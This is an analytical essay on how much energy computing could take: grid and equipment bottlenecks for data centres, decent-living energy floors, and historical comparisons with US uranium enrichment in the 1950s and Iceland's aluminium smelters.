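Data centres can't expand as fast as their owners would like, often because of the grid. Companies can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line often takes longer, and permits alone can take years. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. That figure includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, and developers will never build some of these projects. In Denmark, Finland, Texas and northern Virginia, planned data centres alone would need far more power than the local grids can currently supply at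 their peak.

Some developers, mainly in the United States, are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas. But turbines are in short supply, and orders for them rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA estimates that a reliable gas supply on site also requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. The power that AI servers draw can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, although batteries can absorb the swings. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of these gas projects had started clearing land or building.

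The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the building, are also in short supply. So are some components of AI chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and the IEA expects it to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers also lack enough capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor into a single unit. A finished building with a grid connection uses little electricity until the chips arrive.

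The IEA expects these shortages to persist in the coming years and has lowered its projection to allow for them. Even so, it estimates that the capacity of the 93 data centres it tracks that are built specifically for AI grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. Once complete, they would have about 50 GW.

None of these shortages permanently limits computing's growth. High prices give manufacturers a reason to make more turbines, transformers and memory chips. New factories take years to build, and manufacturers may hesitate if they fear the boom will end before the factories open. But even if a shortage halved the growth rate for five years, computing could still reach a much larger share of energy use later. The IEA thinks the bottlenecks make very rapid growth before 2030 less likely, and that clearing them could lead to higher demand afterwards.

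Grids can also expand, but at a high cost. The IEA estimates that annual grid spending would have to rise about 50% from $400 billion by 2030 just to meet its forecast demand. The world would need at least 25 million kilometres of new lines over the next decade.

Better use of existing lines would help sooner. Grid companies build for the busiest hours, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Under a non-firm connection, a customer gets access earlier and accepts that the grid operator can cut its supply when electricity is short (curtailment). The IEA calculates that such agreements could make room for 750 to 900 GW of the projects now waiting, and better equipment on the lines for another 450 to 700 GW.

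Money may limit the growth of data centres more than equipment does. Investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects another $4 trillion by 2030, including chips and energy equipment. Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. The IEA says that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund themselves, so growth depends on whether lenders and shareholders keep expecting a good return. If they stopped expecting one, construction would slow even with plenty of electricity.

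### How AI changes other energy use

AI can also save energy outside data centres, for instance by adjusting a factory's machines or a building's heating more precisely than a person would. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 EJ a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy, if companies adopted them widely. That is more than three times the 3.6 EJ of electricity that data centres would use in 2030. Data centres would need about 8 EJ if we count the fuel burned to generate that electricity, which is still less than the savings.

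But 13 EJ is a potential saving, and much of it may never materialise. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle to using more AI. Old equipment that computers can't control and poor access to data also get in the way. Higher consumption would probably offset some of the savings, since a factory with lower energy costs can cut its prices and sell more.

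AI could also raise energy use by making economies grow faster. The IEA and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, modelled task by task how much AI might increase productivity, and what the extra output would mean for energy. They found that world energy demand in 2035 could be 1% to 4% higher than without this extra growth. That would be 6 to 24 EJ on today's total of 600 EJ of primary energy, so the increase might be smaller than the savings or nearly twice as large. It is modest because most of the extra output would come from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where growth takes relatively little energy.

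The savings and the extra growth would tend to occur together, since both depend on how widely companies use AI. The IEA's figures don't show which would be larger. The agency expects energy policies and energy technology to affect total demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

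## The least energy ten billion people need

Computing could take at most the energy that remains once people have enough to live on. Researchers have estimated that minimum by adding up the energy needed for a modest but decent life. The lowest estimates are about 150 EJ of final energy in 2050 for nearly ten billion people. The world already uses about 450 EJ a year, so at most two-thirds would remain for computing and everything else. Less favourable assumptions greatly reduce that share, in some cases to zero.

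### Adding up a decent life

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020) calculated the least energy a population needs for a stated standard of living. They started from a list of basic material needs drawn up by Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min. For each item, they set an amount per person and multiplied it by the energy needed to supply one unit with the most efficient technology. They then added up the results, including the energy for making buildings, vehicles and appliances.

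For example, each person gets 20 litres of hot water a day at 50°C, or 7,300 litres a year. A boiler that is 95% efficient uses about 4.4 kilojoules to warm a litre by one degree. If the water arrives at 15°C, warming it by 35 degrees takes 7,300 × 4.4 × 35 kilojoules, or 1.1 gigajoules (GJ, a billion joules) a year.

The table gives their results in round numbers. The world totals assume 9.7 billion people.

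| Need | GJ per person a year | World total in 2050 | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | 29 EJ | 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day; a cooker and a fridge-freezer in each home |
| Transport | 3 | 29 EJ | 5,000 to 15,000 km of travel a year |
| Housing | 1.5 | 15 EJ | 15 square metres each, at about 20°C all year |
| Health care | 1.5 | 15 EJ | Hospitals, medicines, ambulances |
| Water and waste | 1.5 | 15 EJ | 50 litres of water a day, 20 of them hot |
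| Clothing, schools, communications | nearly 2 | 18 EJ | 4 kg of new clothes a year; school from 5 to 19; a phone each and a laptop per home |
| Shops, freight, power supply | 3 | 29 EJ | Services that the other rows depend on |
| Total | 15.3 | 149 EJ | |

The supplement to *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* describes a scenario in which four people share a home of 60 square metres. They each eat less than 15 kg of meat a year, under half of today's world average, and take one short or medium-haul return flight every three years. Most of their motorised travel on land is by bus and train.

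A floor of 15.3 GJ a year is an average of 485 watts. With the energy in the food itself, which the model leaves out, it would be nearly 590 watts, slightly less than the 610 watts that people used in Tudor England. (The modern figure is mostly final energy, so the primary total would be higher.)

The minimum estimated by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues includes about 0.4 GJ per person for networks and data centres, or 3.9 EJ worldwide. That is 2.6% of the minimum and more than twice what data centres used in 2025.

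### How firm the floor is

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, reached almost the same total, 156 EJ a year in 2050, using today's technology instead of the best available. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because both teams used Rao and Min's list and Rao worked on both papers. Kikstra and colleagues also assumed half a billion fewer people and less travel, which offset the less efficient technology. Their figure for running transport alone is 65 EJ, more than double the 29 EJ in the table.

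Transport is generally the least certain part of these models. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards*, reviewed 96 studies and found that estimates of transport needs varied the most. The minimum energy needed can be far lower in a country with good railways than in one where people need cars to get to work.

A newer model, in *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios* (Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025), puts the floor higher for now. It estimates that decent living took 22.3 GJ per person with the vehicles, buildings and factories of 2020, more than half of it for transport. In the paper's sustainable development scenarios, electric cars, heat pumps and a shift away from private cars help cut the floor to between 12 and 16 GJ by 2040. Without new climate policies, it falls only to 19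 or 20 GJ. Most published floors lie between about 10 and 30 GJ, according to *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland and the space for affluence* (2025).

### What the floor leaves for computing

If $F$ is the floor and $T$ is total energy use, the share free for other purposes is

$$1 - \frac{F}{T}$$

If the floor is 149 EJ and the total is 450 EJ, 67% of the energy is left for other uses. For the same 9.7 billion people, a floor of 10 GJ per person would leave 78%, and a floor of 30 GJ per person would leave 35%.

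These are shares of final energy, most of which is fuel, but computers need electricity. The low floor also depends on electric machines. Meeting all of it with electricity would take about 41,000 TWh of electricity a year, 45% more than the world used in 2025. At today's primary-energy factor of 2.3, generating that much would use 343 EJ of the world's 600 EJ of primary energy, leaving 43% of it. Meeting the floor with today's mix of fuels and electricity would leave 67%. The real figure would lie between the two, because some uses, such as planes and cement kilns, would probably still burn fuel. A grid run on wind, solar and hydropower would avoid nearly all the conversion losses.

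Either way, the limit is far above present use. Today's power stations could turn 43% of primary energy into about 64 times as much electricity as data centres used in 2025.

The floor's share of energy use also varies widely between regions. On Kikstra and colleagues' 2025 estimates, it would have taken 27% of North America's final energy in 2020, 36% of eastern Asia's and 40% of Europe's, but 89% of southern Asia's and 99% of Africa's, leaving those last two regions very little to spare. This doesn't lower the world limit, because data centres can be built where energy is available, but an African country could not devote close to two-thirds of its energy to computing without a much larger supply.

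Billions of people still use less energy than this minimum. Kikstra and colleagues estimate the shortfall at 57 to 60 EJ a year. *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2026) puts it at 68 EJ, about as much as the highest-earning 2% of people together use beyond 300 GJ each. Data centres use 1.75 EJ, about 3% of the shortfall, so computing is not what keeps these people short of energy today.

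### Where well-being stops rising

Another way to set a floor is to compare countries and find the level of energy use above which people's lives are no better. *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), a study led by the earth scientist Rob Jackson, compared 140 countries. The benefits level off at 75 GJ per person a year or less, according to the Cool Coalition (2022), a UN-backed network that promotes efficient cooling. Stanford University (2022), where Jackson works, reports that the world average of 79 GJ could in principle bring everyone close to the best levels of health and happiness.

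If everyone needs at least that average, no energy is left for computing. The 79 GJ is primary energy, so the relevant total is the world's supply of 600 EJ. Supplying 79 GJ each to 9.7 billion people would take about 770 EJ, so the supply would have to grow by 28% before anything was left over. Even so, 79 GJ is only about half the 150 GJ at which Lambert and colleagues found that living standards stopped improving.

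A study of British spending reached a similar result. In *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, McElroy and O'Neill (2024) priced two baskets of goods and traced the energy used to provide them through existing supply chains. The first basket, based on Rao and Min's list, took 89 GJ per person. The second, based on what British focus groups considered the minimum acceptable standard, with additions such as universities and government, took 165 GJ. That is more than the average person in the world uses by the same accounting, so the second basket too would leave no energy to spare.

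Adding up a list of needs tends to give too low a figure, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge, because it is easier to forget an item than to count it twice. McElroy and O'Neill's list, for example, omits beds, police and courts. Comparing countries, or tracing present supply chains, gives too high a figure because it includes waste, such as the energy lost from badly insulated houses. The list is the better guide to a physical maximum, but the higher figures are more useful for the next decade or two, because most of today's houses and roads will still be in use.

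### Unequal shares, old equipment and the computers themselves

The 67% assumes that nobody uses more than they need. If some people do, a country's average has to be well above the floor for its poorest people to reach it. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, estimate how far above. They use the Gini coefficient $G$, which is 0 when everyone uses the same amount and 1 when one person uses everything. Their examples fit a simple rule for the average that brings the poorest tenth up to the floor:

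$$\text{average needed} = \text{floor} \times \frac{1 + G}{1 - G}$$

India has an estimated floor of 20.5 GJ per person and an inequality coefficient of 0.3, so it needs an average of 38 GJ per person, but it uses only 17 GJ. For the world, inequality within countries raises the requirement from 22 GJ to 43 GJ per person. Actual use is 55 GJ, so 22% of it is left to spare instead of 60%. If every country were as equal as Norway or Slovenia, with a coefficient of about 0.2, roughly 40% would be left.

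People might not want complete equality either. *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* (Millward-Hopkins, 2022) used surveys of what people consider fair and found that this level of inequality would raise the energy needed by 40%. Letting the top 1% in each country live like today's super-rich would add another 22 EJ, or 12 times what data centres use. Even the scenario with "fairly large" inequality is much more equal than today's world, because it removes the gap between rich and poor countries.

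Technology matters about as much. The 149 EJ assumes that builders replace all the world's homes, schools and hospitals with highly efficient ones by 2050. Thoroughly renovating the old buildings instead would change the total by less than 2%, but leaving them as they are would raise it more. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also ran their 2020 model with less advanced technology, which raised the minimum to 26 GJ per person. More generous living, with three people to a home, more meat and more driving and flying, raised it to 24 GJ. Both changes together raised it to about 40 GJ.

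| Assumptions | People | Final energy needed | Left over from 450 EJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best technology, equal shares | 9.7 billion | 149 EJ | 67% |
| Best technology, inequality that people consider fair | 8.5 billion | 175 EJ | 61% |
| Equipment of 2020, equal shares | 9.7 billion | 217 EJ | 52% |
| Best technology, fairly large inequality | 8.5 billion | 269 EJ | 40% |
| Less advanced technology, more generous living, equal shares | 9.7 billion | just under 400 EJ | about 12% |
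| Best technology now on sale, fairly large inequality | 10 billion | 460 EJ | none |

Reaching the floor also takes a one-off input of energy. Kikstra and colleagues estimated in 2021 that building the missing homes, railways, clinics and other infrastructure would take 290 EJ, or about 12 EJ a year until 2040. That annual amount is nearly seven times what data centres use now, but less than 3% of the world's final energy.

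None of these figures includes the energy used by the industry that would build the computers. Chip plants, server factories and extra power stations would draw on the same surplus. If they used one unit of energy for every five that the computers used, a limit of 67% would fall to 56%. The true ratio is unknown for construction on such a scale, and it would be highest while the number of computers was growing fastest. Those industries would also need engineers. McElroy and O'Neill point out that their decent living scenario stops at nine years of schooling, which would make highly skilled workers hard to find.

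### A maximum, not a forecast

People use the energy above the floor for larger homes, car journeys, restaurant meals, armies and much else, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether they would give any of that up for more computing. Data centres use only about 0.6% of the 300 EJ that the lowest floor would leave. Computing has always used far less energy than this limit allows, so the limit can't explain why computing's share of all energy use is 0.4% rather than 4%, and it is little help in predicting the share in 2040.

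The limit on computing's share of energy rises with the energy supply. The floor depends on how many people there are and how they live, so if neither changes, all additional energy is surplus. With a large enough supply, the choice of floor hardly affects the limit. Doubling final energy to 900 EJ would raise the limit from 67% to 83%, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 97%. With Jackson's threshold of 79 GJ, doubling primary energy to 1,200 EJ would raise the limit from zero to 36%, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 87%.

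The floor's share of the world's energy also depends on projected total demand. Kikstra and colleagues found in 2021 that their floor would be 23% to 28% of the world's energy use in 2050 if present trends continued, which leaves at least 72% for other uses. In scenarios that limit warming to 2°C, the world uses less energy in total, so the same floor takes 27% to 42%.

The floor may not stay the same for that long, since people's idea of a decent life changes. In 1985 the physicist José Goldemberg and colleagues put the energy for "basic needs and much more" at about 30 GJ per person. The 2020 list adds phones, laptops and data networks, yet its total is half as large, mainly because Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume much better technology. Efficiency could keep lowering the floor, or the floor could rise as people come to regard more things as necessities, as the British focus groups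 already do.

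## Uranium enrichment in the United States, 1943 to 1957

The American nuclear weapons programme used 1% of the country's electricity in 1950 and nearly 9% in 1956. Most of the power went to enriching uranium, which nobody had done on an industrial scale before 1943. Household electricity use nearly doubled over the same six years, so the programme's growth did not depend on households using less. American data centres now use about 5% of the country's electricity.

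### Why enrichment took so much electricity

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A weapon needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, but the two forms are chemically almost identical, so engineers have to separate them using the difference in their mass, which is about 1%.

The first large plant, Y-12 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used machines called calutrons, which fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms followed a slightly tighter curve into a separate collector. The magnets and beams ran day and night to produce a few grams per machine.

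Gaseous diffusion soon replaced this method. Compressors pushed a uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, and the molecules containing uranium-235 moved through slightly faster. The molecules' masses are 349 and 352 units, so the difference in speed is a factor of √(352/349), or 1.0043. Even a perfect barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only 0.43%. Getting from 0.7% to 90% means raising that ratio about 1,250-fold, and the number of stages needed is

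$$n = \frac{\ln 1250}{\ln 1.0043} \approx 1{,}700$$

Real barriers separated uranium isotopes less effectively than ideal ones, so plants needed more stages, and compressors had to restore the gas pressure at each stage. Electricity made up 85% to 90% of a diffusion plant's operating costs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *History of the Production Complex* (1987).

### The one-seventh error

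Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the army district responsible for the wartime bomb project, wrote in his 1987 memoir that Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. A government booklet repeated the figure. Reed checked the figure against the records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found it about 16 times too high.

Oak Ridge's use peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. The country was generating about 272.8 billion a year, or 22.7 billion a month, so the share was

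$$\frac{0.2}{22.7} = 0.9\%$$

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplied Oak Ridge. TVA's power stations had a capacity of 2,507 megawatts in August 1945, and the lines into Oak Ridge could carry 310 megawatts, about an eighth of that. Oak Ridge's share is larger when measured against the electricity TVA actually generated. Time magazine reported that TVA generated nearly 12 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, or about a billion a month. Oak Ridge's 200 million a month would be a fifth of that.

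The same plant therefore used 0.9% of the nation's electricity but about 20% of its supplier's, so it burdened one region's grid far more than the country as a whole. Nichols's version also fails a simple check, because one-seventh of national generation would have averaged about 4,400 megawatts, far more than all of TVA's power stations could produce.

Electricity still influenced where the plants went. Planners chose the Knoxville area in April 1942 because they thought power would be the project's main need and war industries were straining the national supply. General Leslie Groves, who took over the project that September, later agreed to put the plutonium reactors in another state, partly because they would have taken electricity and builders from the other plants at Oak Ridge.

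But TVA added about 1,000 megawatts of capacity between November 1942 and August 1945, more than three times what Oak Ridge could draw.

### Three plants and the power stations built for them

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. President Truman approved a large increase in uranium and plutonium production that October and another in January 1952. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over weapons production, expanded Oak Ridge and built two more diffusion plants, at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio.

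The first criteria for the Paducah site were electricity supply and safety from Soviet bombers. Each candidate area needed 330 megawatts available immediately and the potential for another 750 to 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. For the third plant, the commission's consultants favoured the Ohio River valley because it was the only area they studied with enough electricity to start the plant before its own power stations were ready. The valley's other industries could also absorb the electricity if the plant closed, which would make the power contracts cheaper to cancel. A North Dakota senator lobbied hard for his state, but it had no such market for surplus power.

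At full capacity the three plants would need 47.2 TWh a year, according to an estimate that Barton obtained from the commission in 1954 and reported in *Atomic Energy and the Ohio River*. That was more than France, West Germany or Japan had generated in 1950.

Nearly all the new electricity came from coal. TVA built the 1,600-megawatt Kingston power station for Oak Ridge, and no known coal-fired station was larger until 1963. TVA's *The Kingston Steam Plant* (1965) records that construction began in April 1951, that the ninth and last unit entered service in December 1955, and that the entire net output went to Oak Ridge. For Paducah, TVA built the ten-unit Shawnee station, and five private utilities built another station at Joppa, Illinois. For Portsmouth, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation built two stations with a combined capacity of 2,390 megawatts and brought them into operation in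 1955. Barton puts the coal for the three enrichment plants at 18.3 million tons a year.

Taxpayers bore most of the cost, though not always directly. Barton puts the cost of the three enrichment sites at $3.7 billion. Congress appropriated the $198 million for Kingston. Private companies paid for the Joppa station and the two stations for Portsmouth, with the government as their customer. The Ohio Valley company, which 15 utilities had formed for the purpose, signed a 25-year agreement with the commission in October 1952. Time reported that it then sought to raise $420 million from bonds and notes, in addition to $20 million from its owners. Lenders would probably not have provided 95% of the money without the government as a customer.

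Construction ran into other shortages. Workers at Paducah struck repeatedly for higher wages, and a survey found only 600 rooms to rent near a site that expected 12,000 builders. TVA and the Joppa utilities both missed their completion dates, which TVA's chairman blamed on late equipment and labour troubles, according to Time. The programme also used scarce materials. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, writes that building the new complexes took over 11% of the country's annual nickel production and 34% of its stainless steel. Both shares were larger than the programme's peak share of the country's electricity.

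### The peak year and the 6.7% figure

The best official record is the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, a table with a separate column for the nuclear industry's consumption. The shares below are that column divided by the national total, which includes losses on the wires.

| Year | Nuclear industry's use | All US electricity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 3.1 TWh | 275 TWh | 1.1% |
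| 1950 | 3.8 TWh | 396 TWh | 1.0% |
| 1953 | 14.7 TWh | 522 TWh | 2.8% |
| 1954 | 26.6 TWh | 554 TWh | 4.8% |
| 1955 | 50.1 TWh | 633 TWh | 7.9% |
| 1956 | 60.7 TWh | 689 TWh | 8.8% |
| 1957 | 58.9 TWh | 720 TWh | 8.2% |
| 1960 | 56.9 TWh | 849 TWh | 6.7% |
| 1965 | 38.7 TWh | 1,157 TWh | 3.3% |
| 1970 | 19.7 TWh | 1,642 TWh | 1.2% |

The share peaked in 1956 at 8.8%, or 9.6% of the electricity that reached users after losses on the wires. The column probably includes electricity used by the plutonium plants as well as the enrichment plants. From 1955 the series also counts electricity that the commission's sites generated for themselves, which may exaggerate that year's jump.

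Rhodes gives a lower, often repeated figure of 6.7% for the commission's share in 1957. The Census table doesn't show 6.7% until 1960, so someone may have confused the years. The figure may instead cover only the three diffusion plants, whose 47.2 TWh at full capacity would have been 6.6% of the 1957 total. American Heritage puts the share at 2.5% in 1953, close to the Census Bureau's 2.8%.

The programme's share of all energy was much smaller. Tybout, in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, counts a ton of coal as 7,680 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the diffusion plants' 18.3 million tons contained about 141 billion kilowatt-hours. Tybout puts American energy use in 1952 at 9.75 trillion kilowatt-hours. Allowing for growth to 1956, the coal was about 1.3% of the country's primary energy. If the programme's other electricity had taken as much coal per kilowatt-hour, the total would have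 been 1.7%.

### Whether other users went short

The Census figures show no sign that electricity users outside the nuclear industry had to cut back. Their combined consumption grew by about 8% a year between 1950 and 1956. Total American electricity use grew at about the same rate over the 1940s and 1950s, according to figures published by the National Academies. The nuclear industry took about a fifth of the growth between 1950 and 1956, and homes, shops and factories took the rest.

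Electricity was tightest in 1954, when the nuclear industry took 38% of the growth in supply. Other industries used about 1% less electricity than the year before, while households used 12% more. The recession that year is a more likely cause of the industrial decline than a lack of power.

National totals can hide local shortages. Around 1950, forecasters expected a serious shortage of power for homes and industry in TVA's region, where demand was rising even without the new enrichment plants. The region avoided lasting trouble because the government treated the power stations as part of the weapons programme and built them alongside the enrichment plants. It was harder to get money from Congress to supply TVA's own customers. Federal funds for coal-fired stations became difficult to secure, according to TVA's *The 1950s*, and from 1959 the agency had to finance its power system by selling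 bonds.

Other users' losses are harder to see. The builders, steel and turbines that went into Kingston and Portsmouth could have served other projects, and electricity might have been cheaper with less demand for coal. But these losses were spread thinly across a growing economy, and no household had to give up a tenth of its electricity to supply the programme.

The nuclear industry's consumption grew 16-fold in six years, or 59% a year, compared with 17% for data centres worldwide in 2025. The programme started from a small base and had a single customer that cared more about speed than cost. It could connect its plants to purpose-built power stations within about four years of the decision.

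### How the share fell

At first the nuclear industry's share of the country's electricity fell mainly because supply kept growing. Between 1956 and 1960 the industry's use dropped by only 6% while total use rose by 23%, so its share fell from 8.8% to 6.7%.

By the early 1960s the government had more weapons material than it needed, and in 1964 President Johnson announced a 25% reduction in uranium enrichment and the closure of four plutonium reactors. By 1970 the nuclear industry used a third as much electricity as it had at its peak, and the national supply was 2.4 times as large as it had been then.

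The plants lasted much longer, because nuclear power stations needed enriched uranium too. Paducah kept enriching it until 2013, according to TVA's *Shawnee Fossil Plant*. By then most of the world's enrichment plants used centrifuges, which need about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same work.

The power stations found other customers, as the consultants had hoped. The Ohio Valley company's contract with the government ended in 2003, and since then all its capacity has gone to the utilities that own it. Kingston is still running. TVA decided in 2024 to close it by the end of 2027 but has since taken steps to keep it open because demand for electricity is rising.

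### What the Second World War took

The war took a far larger share of the economy than enrichment ever did. It absorbed about two-fifths of American output in 1943 and 1944, and about half of British output from 1941 onwards. These figures measure spending, including soldiers' pay and food, rather than energy, but they show how much a government can redirect when most people accept the reason.

Americans gave up particular goods during the war, but by the official statistics total household consumption did not fall. Car makers stopped building cars for civilians in early 1942, and the government rationed tyres, petrol, sugar, coffee, meat, butter, tinned food and shoes. It rationed petrol largely to save rubber. Output grew by more than half between 1940 and 1944, mostly because the country had begun with idle factories and millions of unemployed people.

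Between 1940 and 1944, industrial electricity use rose by 69% and household use by 44%, according to the Census Bureau. The government never rationed electricity in the home, although it banned lit signs and shop displays for three months in early 1945 to save coal. Industry's share of all electricity rose only from 51% in 1940 to 58% in 1943. A car factory that switched to making tanks still counted as industry, so a huge change in what the country made needed only a modest change in each sector's share of electricity.

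Britain had less spare capacity, and its people gave up more. Household spending fell by about 15% after inflation. Rationing covered clothes, petrol and most basic foods except bread and potatoes, and for almost three years private motorists had no basic petrol ration.

American rationing lasted less than four years for most goods. Petrol rationing ended the day after Japan's surrender was announced, and sugar, the last item, was rationed until 1947. Voters and Congress had little patience for controls once the war ended, and military spending fell below a tenth of output within two years. Britain, short of dollars to pay for imports, began rationing bread after the war and didn't end meat rationing until 1954.

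The United States built its enrichment plants of the 1950s during a much lighter mobilisation than that of the Second World War. Defence spending peaked at about 14% of output during the Korean War. The government again controlled some prices and allocated scarce metals, but it did not bring back rationing of food or petrol.

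## Iceland, where aluminium smelters take most of the electricity

Aluminium smelters use about 60% of Iceland's electricity, nearly seven times the share of American electricity that the US nuclear weapons programme used in its peak year. In 2013 they used up to 70%. Most of Iceland's other energy is geothermal heat and imported oil, and when those are included, the smelters' share falls to about a quarter.

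Aluminium smelters, silicon plants and data centres together used 78% of Iceland's electricity in 2023, according to the Government of Iceland's *Skýrsla umhverfis-, orku- og loftslagsráðherra um raforkumálefni*, a report to parliament. This latest official figure doesn't separate out the smelters, but their share can be estimated from their output. Norðurál, which runs one of the three smelters, used 4.6 TWh in 2024 to make 308,000 tonnes of metal, or 14.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) a tonne. AlCircle's *Aluminium contributes 38% of the total exports of Iceland* puts the combined capacity of the three at over 800,000 tonnes a year. Making that much metal at Norðurál's rate would use about 12 TWh, or 59% of the 20.2 TWh that Iceland generated in 2023.

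### Why aluminium takes so much electricity

Smelters start from alumina, a white powder in which aluminium is tightly bound to oxygen. They dissolve it in molten salt at about 960°C and pass an electric current through the bath to separate the two. Each atom of aluminium needs three electrons, which fixes the electric charge for a tonne of metal at 2.98 million ampere-hours, however good the equipment. Energy is charge multiplied by voltage, and a smelting cell runs at roughly 4.3 volts:

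$$2.98 \text{ million ampere-hours} \times 4.3 \text{ volts} = 12.8 \text{ MWh}$$

About 6% of the current produces no aluminium, which raises the figure to 13.6 MWh per tonne. Fans, pumps and electrical losses account for most of the remaining electricity use. The total is about four times the electricity that making a tonne of steel with hydrogen would take.

Alumina is easy to ship, so companies build smelters where electricity is cheap. Norðurál imports 2.4 tonnes of raw material for every tonne of metal it makes.

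### Dams, contracts and the price of aluminium

Iceland's rivers and volcanic heat could supply far more electricity than its people needed, but it had no cable to sell the surplus abroad. Energy Connects' *Geothermal Powerhouse Iceland Struggles With Lack of Electricity* reports that the country considered building one but, for economic reasons, never did. Instead, smelters used the electricity to make aluminium for export.

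The state set up the power company Landsvirkjun in 1965, and its first big hydropower station supplied the country's first smelter. Intellecon (2025), a consultancy, finds that large users' share of electricity rose from just over half in the early 1990s to about 80%. The biggest jump came between 2005 and 2008, when the country's total electricity use grew by 90%. Most of that growth went to heavy industry, especially a new smelter owned by the American company Alcoa. Landsvirkjun built the 690-megawatt Kárahnjúkar hydropower station to supply that smelter.

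New power stations supplied the smelters, so households did not have to use less electricity. The main loss was land. The Kárahnjúkar reservoir covers about 57 square kilometres of highland that environmental groups had campaigned to protect.

A dam takes decades to pay for, so Landsvirkjun needed customers who would commit for a long time. Norðurál signed its first contract in 1997, for 107 megawatts over 20 years, and another 20-year contract in 2005 for 292 megawatts. Such contracts can include a take-or-pay clause, under which the smelter pays for a set fraction of the electricity whether it uses it or not. Many also tie the price of electricity to the price of aluminium on the London Metal Exchange:

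$$\text{electricity price per MWh} = \frac{\text{aluminium price per tonne} \times \text{agreed share}}{14.2}$$

At an assumed 14.2 megawatt-hours per tonne, a smelter that agreed to pay 15% of the aluminium price for its power would pay about $26 per MWh when aluminium sold for $2,500 a tonne. Its power bill rises and falls with the metal price, so the power company bears part of the loss when prices fall and shares the gain when they rise, as they did in 2025.

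Norðurál's newer electricity contracts are shorter. One with Reykjavík Energy (2025) lasts up to five years, and Reykjavík Energy expects it to be considerably more profitable than the contracts it replaces. Another, with Landsvirkjun (2026), covers up to 250 megawatts for seven years. The sellers presumably have more bargaining power now because electricity is no longer plentiful.

### From a share of electricity to a share of energy

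Iceland used 168.7 petajoules (PJ, 10^15 joules) of energy in 2024 (Statistics Iceland, 2026). Electricity made up 40% of it, district heating 26%, jet fuel and kerosene 13%, and diesel and petrol 12%. The smelters' 12 TWh is about 43 PJ, or 26% of the total.

The smelters' share of primary energy is higher. Geothermal stations generate 30% of Iceland's electricity, and such stations typically convert only about an eighth of the heat they extract to electricity. Including the lost heat nearly doubles the country's total energy use and raises the smelters' share to about 40%, if they use the same mix of hydropower and geothermal power as the rest of the country. The 40% figure overstates what the country gives up, since much of the lost heat is too far from any town to be used.

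### Why the world could not copy Iceland

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, and their homes use only about 5% of the electricity, according to IceNews' *Electricity in Iceland*. Hot water from underground heats nine homes in ten, so cold weather adds little to electricity demand. All users outside heavy industry (homes, shops, farms and smaller firms) took about 18% of the electricity in 2023, but that was still more than 9 MWh per person, over two and a half times the world average for all uses, including industry. The total supply was so large that other users had plenty of electricity even though the smelters took most of it.

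Trade, as much as hydropower, lets Iceland use most of its electricity to smelt aluminium. The country makes about 2 tonnes of aluminium per resident each year, far more than Icelanders could use, and exports nearly all of it. It imports most of its manufactured goods, more than half of its vegetables and nearly all of its grain, as PC Gamer's *Iceland's prime minister favors farming over finance* reports.

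The world cannot save energy by importing food and goods as Iceland does. If every country made as much aluminium per person as Iceland, smelters would need almost nine times the electricity the world now uses. The world actually makes about 73 million tonnes a year, which at 14.2 MWh a tonne takes a little over 1,000 TWh, or just under 4% of its electricity. That share is a better guide than Iceland's 60% to how much one energy-intensive product can take worldwide, and it is still about twice what data centres use.

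Data centres can use trade in the same way. *Iceland* (2026), a report by the Icelandic bank Íslandsbanki, describes them as exporting electricity indirectly through fibre-optic cable.

Depending on a few large users is risky for the seller too. In October 2025 a transformer failure stopped two-thirds of Norðurál's production, and power companies could not send the unused electricity abroad. Landsvirkjun's sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 4% lower than a year earlier, according to its *Upplýsingar úr uppgjöri*, even though it was already cutting supplies to large users in late 2024.

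### Who lost power in the dry winters

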